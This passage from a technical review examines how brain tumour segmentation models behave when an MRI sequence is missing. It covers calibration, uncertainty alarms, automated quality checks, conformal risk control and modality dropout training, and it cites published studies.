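Repeated runs can also separate doubt that comes from the image, called aleatoric, from doubt that comes from the model, called epistemic. Suppose two voxels both have an average tumour probability of 0.5. Every run gives 0.5 for the first, which suggests that the image is ambiguous there. For the second, half the runs give 0.01 and half give 0.99, which suggests that the model hasn't learned enough to classify it. The entropy of the average probability is 0.69 for both voxels, but the average of the single runs' entropies is 0.69 for the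 first and 0.06 for the second.

A hospital or manufacturer may not need a new network to estimate uncertainty. Wong and colleagues added dropout to a network that was already trained, and *Segmentation Confidence for Arbitrary CNNs* (Oguz, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explores several uncertainty methods that work with existing networks.

### Calibration across all fifteen subsets

The most direct evidence on missing channels comes from *Missing Modality-Aware Calibration for Trustworthy Brain Tumor Segmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the multiple sclerosis study by Lee, Wong and So. Lee, Kim and colleagues measured calibration in 100 BraTS 2020 patients on all fifteen subsets of the four sequences. Their main test used DC-Seg (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), a network designed for missing sequences and trained with modality dropout, so the results don't show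 how a standard model would behave.

For the enhancing tumour, calibration depended almost entirely on T1ce. These are six of the fifteen subsets, with ECE in percentage points:

| Images available | Dice | ECE | ECE after Lee and colleagues' correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.836 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| No FLAIR | 0.836 | 10.1 | 6.6 |
| T1ce only | 0.800 | 12.8 | 8.8 |
| No T1ce | 0.526 | 38.0 | 23.4 |
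| FLAIR only | 0.424 | 46.9 | 27.0 |
| T1 only | 0.409 | 46.8 | 25.1 |

Before correction, the eight subsets with T1ce had an average ECE of about 11 points, and the seven without it averaged 41. Calibration was much better with T1ce alone than with the other three images together. A rule that lowered the model's confidence by a fixed amount for each missing image would therefore correct some subsets too much and others too little.

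ECE doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough. For the enhancing tumour without T1ce, the model was almost certainly too confident, since so much of its outline was wrong. The whole-tumour results are harder to interpret. Without T1ce, Dice barely changed (0.901, against 0.908 with all four images), but ECE rose from 13.0 to 21.5, so calibration can worsen even where the outline is still good.

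More accurate networks were not always better calibrated. Averaged over all subsets, DC-Seg had a higher Dice on the enhancing tumour (0.668) than RobustSeg, the network by Chen, Dou and colleagues (0.630), but its expected calibration error (ECE) was also higher (24.8 against 21.2).

### Correcting the confidence

Lee and colleagues compared several ways to improve DC-Seg's calibration. The table gives the average ECE for the enhancing tumour over all fifteen subsets.

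| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| No correction | 24.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five runs | 24.8 |
| One temperature for the whole model | 24.0 |
| A separate temperature for each voxel | 16.5 |
| Lee and colleagues' correction | 15.1 |

Monte Carlo dropout did not change the average. Five runs may have been too few, since other researchers have found that uncertainty estimates settle only after 20 to 30 runs. But more runs might not have helped, because the average of many overconfident predictions can still be overconfident.

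The other three methods use a temperature, a number that makes a network's probabilities less or more extreme. A network calculates a raw score for each label, then converts the scores into probabilities. If a voxel scores 4 for healthy and 0 for tumour, the probability of healthy is 0.98. Dividing both scores by a temperature of 2 lowers that probability to 0.88, and dividing them by 4 lowers it to 0.73. Healthy still has the higher score, so the label stays the same. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) describes the standard version, which chooses a single temperature using data held back from training.

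A single temperature can't suit both a complete scan and a scan without T1ce. Lee and colleagues' correction calculates a separate one for each voxel:

1. It gives the voxel a difficulty score by comparing the network's internal description of it with the typical description for the chosen label and with the average over all voxels. The score is high if the voxel is unusual for its label but otherwise ordinary, which suggests that the label may be wrong.
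2. It receives a list of the available and missing channels, and converts each entry into a set of numbers that it learned in training.
3. A small network combines this information with the raw scores and the internal description to produce the voxel's temperature.
4. The software divides the voxel's raw scores by that temperature.

The team trained the correction on 50 other patients, with channels randomly removed, and left the segmentation network unchanged. Training on about half as many patients gave nearly the same result. A hospital could probably collect enough cases of its own, although an expert would need to outline each one.

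Allowing the temperature to vary between voxels produced most of the improvement, lowering the average from 24.8 to 16.5 without the list or the difficulty score. The full method lowered it by only another 1.4 points. On a second dataset, FeTS 2024, the two methods gave almost the same ECE for the enhancing tumour with T1 alone (21.8 and 21.7). The full method's advantage was larger with RobustSeg on BraTS 2020, where it reached 15.8, while separate temperatures alone made almost no difference (21.0, against 21.2 uncorrected).

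After correction, the subsets without T1ce still had an average ECE of about 24 points, more than twice the uncorrected ECE on complete scans. Lee and colleagues also note that the model remained too confident near tumour borders. The correction never changes a label, so it leaves a Dice score of 0.409 unchanged.

The correction also relies on an accurate list of the available channels. The list would be wrong if a nearly blank T1ce file passed as a real image. With an accurate list, the software can report that T1ce is missing without calculating any probabilities.

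Some methods for handling missing channels could remove the uncertainty that would otherwise serve as a warning. *ACN* (2021) trains one network path on all the images and another on a reduced set, and reports that the reduced path tends to give uncertain, high-entropy predictions. The method then trains the reduced path to have entropy closer to that of the full path. This may improve the outlines, but it would also make an alarm based on high entropy less likely to go off.

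### More disagreement with fewer images

Repeated sampling was more encouraging in one patient. Nguyen and colleagues drew five outlines of the same tumour for each of seven subsets of the four images, and published one slice from each. With all four images, the outlines differed only in a thin band along the border. With T1ce alone, they disagreed over most of the tumour, and two of the five missed nearly all of it. The outlines visibly disagreed more when FLAIR was absent.

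This is how a good alarm should behave, but a result from one patient can't show how often it would work. The paper cites a table as evidence across the whole test set, but the table contains only Dice scores and no measure of disagreement. The paper also doesn't compare the method with Monte Carlo dropout or an ensemble.

Single outlines from this model were much less accurate than averages of five, even on complete scans. The five outlines for many complete scans must therefore have differed by more than a thin band. An alarm would have to distinguish this ordinary disagreement from the extra disagreement caused by a missing image. Unlike a standard model, this one had also trained on every subset of images, so it had learned that T1ce alone is compatible with many different outlines.

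### Certain and wrong on complete scans

Wong and colleagues tested Monte Carlo dropout on 126 BraTS 2021 patients who had all four images. They ran each scan 20 times through each of two networks. They took the first, SegResNet, from the MONAI toolkit and added dropout afterwards. They trained the second, UNet-Res, themselves, with dropout from the start.

They first asked whether wrong voxels had higher entropy than correct ones. The measure was AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong voxel has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing would give 0.5. Both networks scored about 0.98, which looks excellent, but their behaviour on the enhancing tumour was very different:

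| Network | AUROC, wrong against correct voxels | Enhancing tumour (Dice) | Enhancing tumour (average entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegResNet | 0.977 | 0.918 | 0.336 |
| UNet-Res | 0.975 | 0.714 | 0.054 |

UNet-Res was much less accurate on this region and far more certain. Its entropy was 0.054, about what a voxel has when the network gives one label a probability of 0.99. Patients whose Dice on the enhancing tumour was below 0.6 had about the same entropy as those with good outlines, whereas SegResNet's entropy tended to rise with the error.

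The high AUROC is misleading because most correct voxels are easy ones, such as healthy brain far from the tumour. If these have an entropy of 0.001, a wrong voxel with an entropy of only 0.01 ranks above them. This ranking raises the AUROC, even though the network still gives the wrong label a probability above 0.99.

Wong and colleagues also report an ECE of 0.915 for UNet-Res on the enhancing tumour, but this figure doesn't fit their other results. They state that about 40% of voxels were truly enhancing tumour at every predicted probability. If so, the gap between the predicted probability and the true proportion could never exceed 0.60, and neither could the ECE. The entropy result is more trustworthy because entropy is calculated without the reference outlines.

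Entropy was more useful for sorting SegResNet's patients. The median whole-tumour Dice was 0.925 in the quarter of patients with the lowest entropy and 0.835 in the quarter with the highest. Reviewing the highest-entropy quarter first would therefore make sense, although many of those outlines would be acceptable.

Each network would need its own entropy threshold. In one patient, UNet-Res failed badly on the whole tumour (Dice 0.552), with an average entropy of 0.179. SegResNet's average entropy for the whole tumour across all patients was 0.296, so a threshold suited to SegResNet would have missed this failure.

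### One uncertainty score for each patient

Uncertainty worked better in a study that averaged it over each patient's tumour. In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) trained a network on 1,466 patients to outline gliomas and predict their genetic type and grade. They tested it on 236 patients from the TCGA archives, all with the four standard sequences, and estimated uncertainty from 30 runs of Monte Carlo dropout per scan.

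The team averaged the entropy over four areas and correlated each average with the Dice score. A correlation of −1 would mean that uncertainty rose exactly as accuracy fell, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Area | Correlation with Dice |
|---|---|
| Whole brain | 0.02 |
| Predicted tumour | −0.83 |
| Predicted tumour plus a 5-voxel margin | −0.79 |
| Whole brain, weighted towards the predicted border | −0.63 |

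The average uncertainty across the whole brain was useless for detecting poor outlines, probably because the many low-uncertainty voxels in healthy tissue outweighed the uncertain ones around the tumour. The average inside the predicted tumour worked well. In 95% of comparisons between an outline with a Dice of 0.70 or less and one with a higher Dice than that, the worse outline had the higher uncertainty. This figure stayed between 93% and 96% when the team moved the Dice limit to 0.60 or 0.80.

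An ensemble of five networks did about as well, at 0.94, and combining it with Monte Carlo dropout gave 0.96. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty made no real difference in detecting bad outlines. All these figures may be slightly optimistic, because Mosquera Rojas and colleagues seem to have chosen the dropout rate and the area using the same patients they tested on.

The area that worked best is poorly suited to a missing FLAIR image, because the average covers only the part of the tumour that the model outlined and leaves out any oedema it missed.

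Adding a margin around the model's outline might help, but only if the model assigns some uncertainty to the voxels inside the margin. If a model outlines a round 50 mL core and misses 46 mL of oedema spread evenly around it, the missed layer is about 6 mm thick, so a 5 mm margin would include most of it. But real oedema is rarely so even and often extends several centimetres in one direction.

The TCGA archives would be a good place to test this, since many of their glioblastoma patients have no FLAIR scan. Mosquera Rojas and colleagues included only complete cases.

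### Why a missed region can look confident

A model can label a voxel healthy with as much confidence as it labels one tumour. When a standard model misses oedema because FLAIR is absent, it labels those voxels healthy rather than leaving them undecided, and the zeros in the FLAIR slot may increase its confidence in that label.

The invented oedema filter from the explanation of zero-filling, 0.3 × T2 + 0.9 × FLAIR with a threshold of 1, can illustrate this. Suppose the network turns the filter's total into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−5 × (total − 1))), which gives 0.5 exactly at the threshold. For the same voxel of oedema, the results are:

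| What is in the FLAIR slot | Filter total | Probability of oedema | Confidence in the chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real FLAIR | 2.25 | 0.998 | 99.8% oedema |
| Zero after normalisation | 0.45 | 0.06 | 94% healthy |
| Zero before normalisation, rescaled with a fixed mean and standard deviation | −2.25 | Below 0.000001 | Over 99.9999% healthy |

In the last row, the filler is so dark that the network gives the wrong answer with higher confidence than it gave the right one. The exact figures depend on the invented formula, but confidence can rise in any network if the filler moves the total further from the threshold.

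Repeating the run won't necessarily expose the error. Monte Carlo dropout randomly disables parts of the network on each run, but the FLAIR channel contains zeros every time. The models in an ensemble start training from different random weights, but if they were all trained on complete scans, they may all treat the zeros as healthy tissue and produce the same error.

In *Beyond Ground Truth*, Mim (2026) observed an extreme version of this problem in dental X-rays. A network outlined structures in 500 test images, and Mim checked whether its overall confidence could identify the poor outlines. For outlines with a Dice below 0.70, confidence did worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.43. For the more serious failures, with a Dice below 0.60, the AUROC fell to 0.35.

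One nearly empty outline had a confidence of 99.96%, because the network gave almost every pixel a probability close to zero, and probabilities near zero raise the confidence score. No channel was missing in this experiment, since an X-ray has only one, but a brain model that marked no enhancing tumour without T1ce could get a high score in the same way. Confidence can't be averaged inside the predicted tumour if the outline is empty, so the software should flag empty outlines separately.

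### When confidence is a usable alarm

A model's confidence is most likely to help detect a failure when the input is complete and the tumour is difficult to outline, as in the study by Mosquera Rojas and colleagues. It may also help if the model was trained with channels missing, because such a model can learn which images make the outline uncertain. Lee and colleagues measured the calibration of models trained this way and found that their confidence didn't reliably match their accuracy, but didn't test whether a drop in confidence could separate failed outlines from good ones.

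The least tested case is a standard model with zeros in place of a channel. None of these studies measured its confidence, and the way such a model processes zeros gives good reason to expect false certainty. A hospital or manufacturer could find out with a simple experiment:

1. Run the model on complete scans and choose an uncertainty threshold that flags only a few of them, such as 5%.
2. Blank one channel in the same scans, using the filler that the hospital's software uses, and run the model again.
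3. Count how many of the bad outlines exceed the threshold.
4. Repeat the count for each tumour region and each channel that patients often lack.

The experiment doesn't need many patients. When the Munich team blanked FLAIR, nearly three-quarters of the whole-tumour outlines had a Dice below 0.72, so 100 patients would provide more than 70 failures. The alarm would be worth having if the threshold flagged 60 of them, but if it flagged only 10, staff who trusted it would be worse off than with no alarm, because 60 or more bad outlines would appear to have passed a check.

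Whatever the hospital's test with blank images shows, high uncertainty is a reason to look at an outline, but clinicians shouldn't skip the review because uncertainty is low. An input check should still be the main way to detect a missing channel, since it can confirm directly that the channel is absent. The model's confidence would be more useful for problems that an input check can miss, such as a slightly blurred FLAIR. The hospital would have to test those separately, using blurred images instead of blank ones.

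## Can a second program catch a bad outline?

A hospital can run a second program to check each outline before anyone uses it. This program has no expert outline for comparison, so it has to work from the outline itself, the images or the results of other models.

Errors caused by missing FLAIR are hard for such a program to catch because the outline looks plausible even without most of the oedema. None of the studies discussed here tested a check on outlines that a standard model had drawn with an empty channel. Except where a test is described, I therefore infer how each check would perform in that case from how it works.

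### Rules about what a tumour should look like

The simplest checks are fixed rules. One rule flags any outline without enhancing tumour. It would catch outlines where the network marks none because T1ce is missing, but it would also flag correct outlines of gliomas that don't enhance.

A rule based on the ratio of oedema to core suits missing FLAIR better. When Öchsner and colleagues blanked FLAIR, the median Dice for oedema was 0.14. If everything the network marked as oedema was correct, it found about 7.5% of the true volume. In a tumour with a 40 mL core and 60 mL of oedema, it would mark about 4.5 mL of oedema, so the ratio would fall from 1.5 to 0.11. A rule that flags ratios below 0.2 would catch this outline. It would also flag tumours that truly have little oedema, which are common in children, so a hospital would have to set the limit using data from its own patients.

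Another rule compares the tumour's volume with its volume on the patient's previous scan. If the rule flags changes of more than 40%, it would catch an unchanged 100 mL tumour that seems to have shrunk to 54 mL, but would miss an unchanged 150 mL tumour that seems to have shrunk to 104 mL. The rule can't help with a first scan, or when both scans lack FLAIR.

Some programs combine several rules into one score. For dental images, Mim gives 40% of the weight to the network's confidence, 40% to the sharpness of the predicted border and 20% to whether the outline is in one piece, then subtracts a penalty for an unrealistic area. An outline of the core alone could score well on all of these, because it has a clear border, forms one piece and has a normal size for a small tumour.

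### Predicting the Dice score

A network can also learn to predict the Dice score an outline would get. In *QCResUNet*, Qiu, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2024) built such a network for brain tumours, which also marks the voxels it predicts are wrong. To produce bad outlines for its training, they trained two segmentation networks on each of seven sets of sequences, such as T1 alone or T1ce with T2. They also saved outlines from half-trained networks and rotated, shifted and stretched expert outlines.

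They tested the checker on 1,251 BraTS patients, 40 patients from sub-Saharan Africa and 175 from Washington University, and report that it predicted quality well in all three groups. The test included outlines from DeepMedic, which were not in the checker's training data.

This is the closest any of these checks has come to being tested on missing channels, since many of the outlines came from networks that never received FLAIR. But those networks were trained to work without it, and such models make milder errors than a standard model with one input left empty. Every patient also had all four images, so the checker was never tested on a patient with an image missing.

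If FLAIR were blank, the checker would receive the same zeros as the segmentation model. If the checker had learned to look for oedema on FLAIR, it would find none outside the outline and might predict a high Dice. A checker trained on only T1, T1ce and T2 would avoid this problem, because it could still compare the outline with the bright area on T2.

A checker can also seem accurate because it recognises which patients are easy to segment. *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (2026) describes AI agents that trained their own Dice predictors. The predicted and true scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 to 0.88 across patients, but only 0.25 across different versions of one patient's outline. Of 38 outlines that had failed at first, the agents repaired 11 with their predictor, 10 without it and 36 when they received the true Dice. A check for missing FLAIR has to make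 the harder, within-patient distinction between a good outline of a tumour and one that leaves out the oedema.

A network can also be trained to predict expert ratings instead of Dice. For *Deep Quality Estimation* (2022), 15 neuroradiologists rated glioma outlines from one to six stars, and a network learned to predict those ratings. Its error was about as large as the difference between two ratings of the same outline by the same expert. In *BrainLesion Suite* (2025), Kofler, Rosier and colleagues offer this network as free software and suggest running it during routine segmentation to catch occasional dramatic failures. A hospital could test it on missing channels by using it to rate two outlines for each patient, one drawn with FLAIR and one without.

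### Training a model on the outline it has to judge

*Reverse Classification Accuracy* (2017) introduced a check that treats the new outline as if it were correct and looks at what follows:

1. Train a small segmentation model on the new image and its outline alone.
2. Run that model on a set of reference images that experts have already outlined.
3. Calculate the Dice score for each reference image, and take the highest as the estimated quality of the new outline.

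The small model should do well on at least one reference image if the new outline is good, and poorly on all of them if it is bad. The method works well on organs. *Automated Quality Control in Image Segmentation* (2019) applied it to 7,250 heart scans from the UK Biobank, with results comparable to a manual check. Newer versions are faster. *ConfIC-RCA* (2025), for example, replaces the small model with an existing network that can work from an example without further training.

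The method is less suited to tumours than to hearts, which look broadly alike. Brain tumours vary so much in location, shape and texture that Qiu and colleagues doubt any reference set could represent them.

Taking the highest score can also make a bad outline look good when FLAIR is missing. Suppose the small model is trained on a core-only outline and then marks exactly the core in every reference patient. If the core makes up 40% of one reference tumour, the Dice is 2 × 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 1) = 0.57. If it makes up 90% of another, the Dice is 0.95. One reference patient with almost no oedema is therefore enough to give the bad outline an excellent estimate. Averaging over all reference patients would lower that estimate, but it would also lower the estimates for good outlines.

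### Comparing the outline with a generated one

A generative network can produce its own version of the outline, which software then compares with the original. *Diffusion-Based Quality Control of Medical Image Segmentations across Organs* (Marcianò, Chaptoukaev and colleagues, 2025) trains a diffusion model to repair damaged outlines, guided by the image and the position of each slice. If the repaired version differs a lot from the original, the original was probably bad.

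In tests on twelve datasets, the estimated Dice had an average correlation of 0.89 with the true Dice and an average error of 0.12. A method that used the outline without the image had a correlation of 0.21. The team created its test outlines by shrinking or expanding expert outlines, cutting holes in them and adding stray blobs, so real failures may look different. The datasets covered organs such as the liver, heart and prostate but no brain tumours.

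A liver outline with a third missing has an abnormal shape, so the model can infer roughly what to restore. But a tumour outline without oedema still looks normal, so the model would have to detect the oedema in the image. Whether it can do so again depends on whether it uses T2 or an empty FLAIR channel.

### Disagreement between models

The best-supported check runs several segmentation models on the same scan and measures how well their outlines overlap. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues, 2024) compared it with other methods on scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, kidney tumours and lungs with COVID-19. Most of the test sets included data unlike the training data, such as scans from new hospitals or scanners.

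They scored each method by accepting outlines one at a time, starting with the most trusted, and tracking the average error (1 − Dice) of those accepted. Suppose four outlines have errors of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8. In the best order, the average error is 0.10 after one outline, 0.10 after two, 0.13 after three and 0.30 after all four. The score is the mean of these four values, 0.16, whereas a random order would score 0.30 on average. A lower score is better, but the score also falls when the segmentation model itself makes fewer errors.

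Many methods start with an uncertainty value for each voxel and combine these into one score per patient. Averaging over the whole image was usually among the worst ways to do this. Voxels at the edge of any outline tend to be uncertain, so a large tumour's outline can look doubtful just because it has a longer border. Zenk and colleagues tried either leaving out the border or using only the least certain small block of the image. Each helped a little on some datasets, but neither was best on all of them.

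They also trained a model to combine five simple features: average confidence inside the outline, outside it and at its border, the outline's size, and its number of separate pieces. This model did at least as well as a version that used a large set of texture measurements. Both improved results on most datasets but failed badly on the prostate scans, where only 26 patients were available for training.

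The method that ranked best overall calculated the Dice between every pair of outlines from an ensemble of five networks and averaged the ten results, without using voxel scores. The same calculation on repeated runs of one network with Monte Carlo dropout came a close second. On the kidney and COVID-19 scans, the best method scored more than 0.1 better than average entropy from a single network. A network that predicted Dice directly often came third, but did much worse on the prostate and COVID-19 data.

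One of the weaker methods measures how far a scan's internal features lie from those of the training scans. On most datasets it was the best at detecting unfamiliar scans, but many unfamiliar scans still had good outlines. It would probably flag a blank FLAIR, but it might equally flag a blank T1, which does far less harm.

Checking for disagreement between models fails when they all make the same mistake. In one kidney scan, the five networks agreed on an extra kidney that wasn't there, so the check missed the error. Five copies of a standard model could likewise agree on an outline that leaves out the oedema. The only published hint about missing channels comes from *Volumetric Latent Diffusion for Brain Tumour Segmentation with Missing Modalities*, where one patient's outlines disagreed more without FLAIR, but that model had been trained on incomplete scans.

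Models of different designs are less likely to fail together. The nnU-Net and SwinUNETR models that Kumar and Aggarwal tested lost very different amounts of accuracy when FLAIR was missing, so their outlines must often have differed.

A dedicated model that never uses FLAIR would be an even better one to compare with the standard model. In the Munich test, the two were almost equally accurate on complete scans, so their outlines would usually be similar. With FLAIR blank, only the standard model failed, and the Dice between their outlines would probably fall to around 0.6, close to the standard model's own score. An alarm for any Dice below 0.8 could catch most of these failures, and perhaps those from a badly blurred FLAIR or a wrong image in the FLAIR slot. It would miss tumours that both models outline badly, and it would give false alarms for patients whose FLAIR shows oedema that the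 other images don't.

### How many alarms would be false?

*Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) tested disagreement between programs of different designs. The hippocampus is a small structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, and doctors measure its volume on a T1 scan. The team combined two neural networks with a program that matches each scan to a library of expert-labelled examples.

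They averaged the three programs' probabilities and calculated the entropy in and just around the predicted hippocampus. An outline counted as a failure if its Dice was below 0.82 or its HD95 was above 2.5 mm. For each of three patient groups, they chose an alarm threshold using 30% of the outlines and tested it on the rest.

The alarm caught 91.7% of the outlines with a low Dice, and 44.2% of its warnings were correct. It caught 88.9% of the outlines with a high HD95, and 40.6% of those warnings were correct. The three groups had only 59 patients in total. If the team counted the left and right sides separately, the test portion had about 83 outlines, and the 91.7% is based on roughly a dozen failures.

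The alarm flagged about 35% of outlines, so for every 100 scans, staff would review about 35 outlines, of which 15 would be failures and 20 would be acceptable. If those 15 are 91.7% of all failures, there would be about 16 in total, and the alarm would miss one or two. The 20 false alarms would come from about 84 good outlines, a false alarm rate of 24%.

The table shows estimates of how the alarm would perform in clinics with more or fewer bad outlines, assuming it still catches 91.7% of failures and flags 24% of good outlines.

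| Bad outlines per 1,000 scans | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 2 | 235 | 7% |
| 164 (as in the study) | 150 | 14 | 200 | 43% |
| 500 | 458 | 42 | 120 | 79% |

If only 2% of outlines are bad, staff would look at about 14 flagged outlines for each real failure, and might soon stop taking the alarm seriously. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more failures. Oliveira-Stahl and colleagues note that the time saved depends on how long reviewing and correcting a flagged outline takes compared with drawing one by hand.

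The same study also tested the effect of motion, using scans of 100 healthy people who either kept still or nodded. Uncertainty was clearly higher on scans that radiologists considered unusable than on those of medium quality, but it did not differ significantly between medium and good scans. Disagreement may therefore help with badly degraded images, but the study can't show what happens when a channel is missing, because these programs use only one channel.

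### Disturbing the network to see whether the outline moves

Training several networks is expensive, so Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, developed a check that needs only one. Inside a segmentation network, each layer produces many feature maps, which are filtered versions of the scan. The average and spread of the values in each map partly reflect the scanner and its settings. The check replaces them with values from a training scan:

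new value = (old value − old average) ÷ old spread × training spread + training average

The network then completes the outline from the altered maps. The check repeats this with four training scans and measures how much the outline changes. A large change suggests that the original outline depended on the scan's appearance as well as on the tumour.

Le and colleagues trained networks on BraTS 2020 or on a glioma collection from Texas, and tested each network on both. They counted the worst 20% of outlines in each test as failures. The table shows averages over the four combinations of training and test data. AUROC measures how well the alarm scores separate failed outlines from the rest.

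| Check | Networks needed | AUROC | Failures found by reviewing 20% of outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 | 0.836 | 56% |
| Repeated runs on altered copies of the scan | 1 | 0.863 | 65% |
| Disagreement between networks | 3 | 0.872 | 65% |
| Replaced feature values | 1 | 0.873 | 64% |
| Replaced feature values plus entropy | 1 | 0.891 | 67% |

The combined check performed best, but it still missed a third of the failures when staff reviewed a fifth of the outlines. Its lead is small, and Le and colleagues chose the combination using the same data they tested it on. On the largest test, with 357 Texas patients, the combination and the three networks scored almost the same, at 0.895 and 0.899. The feature values also reflect the disease, including the tumour's grade, so a large change isn't always due to the scanner.

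The team also tested artificial noise, low resolution and uneven brightness, but not missing channels. With a blank FLAIR, feature maps that combine FLAIR with other images would have unusual averages, and correcting these might bring back some oedema and trigger the alarm. But a feature map that depends on FLAIR alone would be flat. Every value would equal the average, so the formula would give every voxel the same new value and the map would still show no oedema. Testing this would take little work, since it needs no extra training.

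### Warnings with a statistical guarantee

All of these checks need a threshold, and most studies choose one by trial. *Conformal risk control* sets it so that the average share of missed errors stays below a stated limit. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (Paul, Shovo and Lee, 2026) applied this method to outlines of skin lesions and breast tumours.

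In their system, a second network gives each pixel a risk of being wrong, and the software highlights pixels above a threshold for a person to check. The team set the limit for missed errors at 20%. To choose the threshold, they used n separate images with expert outlines, calculated the share of errors left unhighlighted in each, and required:

(sum of the missed shares + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ 0.20

The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the software misses every error in the next image. With 49 images, the shares of errors missed in each image can add up to at most 0.20 × 50 − 1 = 9, so their average has to be 18.4% or less. With fewer images, the average has to be even further below 20%.

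A single threshold met the 20% limit overall by covering the many small errors along the border. It did much worse on errors more than five pixels from the predicted border, where a reviewer following the outline is least likely to look. Paul and colleagues therefore chose separate thresholds for the areas near the border and farther from it.

| Images | Distant errors missed, one threshold | Distant errors missed, two thresholds | Area highlighted, two thresholds |
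|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 31.8% | 19.3% | 11.4% |
| Breast ultrasound | 36.4% | 20.9% | 20.0% |
| Skin lesions, outside collection | 37.1% | 26.2% | 13.9% |

The 20.9% for ultrasound doesn't contradict the guarantee, which applies to the average over many possible sets of images, not to a single test or patient. The guarantee didn't cover the outside collection because its images came from a different population than those used to set the thresholds. After the team reset the thresholds with 100 images from that collection, the average fell to 19.3%.

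A missing FLAIR channel breaks the same requirement. If every scan used to set the thresholds was complete, the guarantee does not apply to a scan with an empty channel. Much of the missed oedema would also lie far from the predicted border, where errors are hardest to cover.

Adding some incomplete scans to the set would restore the guarantee on average, but it would not protect the patients whose scans are incomplete. Suppose 95% of scans are complete and the software misses 16% of their errors, while the other 5% lack FLAIR and it misses 90% of theirs. The average is 0.95 × 16% + 0.05 × 90% = 19.7%, which is within the limit. Scans without FLAIR would need separate thresholds, and the software could apply these only if it could identify which scans lacked FLAIR.

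New thresholds also can't correct a poor risk estimate. In one of Paul and colleagues' examples, the segmentation network missed a small lesion completely and the second network gave it only a slightly raised risk, so the software highlighted just part of it. If both networks received a blank FLAIR, the second might also give the missed oedema a low risk. A threshold low enough to cover the oedema would then highlight much of the healthy brain too.

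## What should be used when a channel is missing?

If a channel is missing, the hospital should first look for the real image, which may be in the archive under another name. If it isn't there, staff can rescan the patient, outline the tumour by hand, use a model trained to work without the image, or generate a substitute. Filling the missing channel with zeros and running the standard model is unsafe when the missing sequence matters for segmenting the region of interest.

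### Getting the real image, or drawing by hand

Rescanning is the only fallback that adds a new measurement of the patient. Acquiring just a missing FLAIR or T2 takes less time than the full protocol. Plain T1 is harder to replace because it has to be acquired before the contrast injection, so staff can't add it at the end of the same session. A missing T1ce may be impossible to replace if the patient can't have the contrast agent.

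A person takes 18 to 41 minutes per patient to outline several tumour tissues, even with semi-automatic tools, compared with 4.5 minutes for nnU-Net on a graphics processor, according to figures that Pemberton and colleagues cite. Ten incomplete scans a week would take someone about three to seven hours. The expert also has to judge the oedema from T2 alone. Even on complete scans, two experts' outlines typically agree with a Dice of only 0.74 to 0.85. But an expert knows which image is missing and can leave a region unmarked.

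### How modality dropout works

Modality dropout changes the training data and leaves the network's design alone. The training loop is:

1. Take a patient with several channels and an expert outline.
2. For each channel that might go missing, replace it with zeros at a chosen probability.
3. If every channel is now blank, draw again.
4. Run the network and compare its output with the expert outline, which stays the same whatever is blank.
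5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce the error, then move to the next patient.

Training reuses each patient's scans many times with different channels blank. A network that relies on FLAIR alone makes large errors whenever FLAIR is blank, so training pushes it to use T2 and T1 as well.

The probabilities decide how much practice the network gets on each subset. Öchsner and colleagues blanked only FLAIR. Pemberton and colleagues blanked T1, T2 and FLAIR independently and always kept T1ce. Phitidis and colleagues first chose how many images to remove, from none to all but one, with equal probability. Some newer networks blank each image half the time. For a patient with four images, these rules give the following shares:

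| Rule | Complete examples | Examples missing only FLAIR |
|---|---|---|
| FLAIR blank 35% of the time | 65% | 35% |
| T1, T2 and FLAIR each blank 20% of the time | 51% | 13% |
| Zero to three images removed, equally likely | 25% | 6% |
| Each image blank 50% of the time | 7% | 7% |

A hospital whose scans only ever lack FLAIR has no reason to train a model on fifteen channel subsets. In the Munich test, the model trained with the first rule nearly matched the dedicated model when FLAIR was missing and showed no measurable loss on complete scans. But it was never trained without T1ce or T2, so it may fail as badly as a standard model when one of those is missing.

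### Pemberton and colleagues: dropout on real hospital scans

Pemberton and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test on patients who really lacked images. They trained DeepMedic, nnU-Net and nvNet (the winner of the 2018 BraTS challenge) on BraTS 2021 and on scans from several hospitals. They replaced missing images with zeros and tested the networks on 227 patients, mostly from hospitals that had supplied no training data.

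The glioblastoma group contained 44 patients with an image missing and 114 with complete scans. The median Dice scores were:

| Network | Whole tumour, incomplete / complete | Tumour core, incomplete / complete | Enhancing tumour, incomplete / complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedic | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.92 | 0.81 / 0.85 |
| nnU-Net | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.84 / 0.87 |
| nvNet | 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.94 | 0.79 / 0.85 |

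None of these differences was statistically significant; the smallest p value was 0.27. As with the low-grade gliomas, that doesn't prove that the networks work as well when an image is missing.

The two columns describe different patients, so a real loss could be hidden if the patients with missing images had tumours that were easier to segment. All three networks also scored 0.03 to 0.06 lower on the enhancing tumour in the incomplete group. Chance could explain this difference, but it is a reason to look further.

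The study was also too small to show equivalence within 0.015, the margin Öchsner and colleagues later used. For nnU-Net on the enhancing tumour, the middle half of the scores spanned 0.10 in the incomplete group and 0.08 in the complete one. If the scores followed a bell curve, the uncertainty in an equivalence test would be about ±0.02. That is wider than the margin, so the test would have failed even if the two groups had identical averages.

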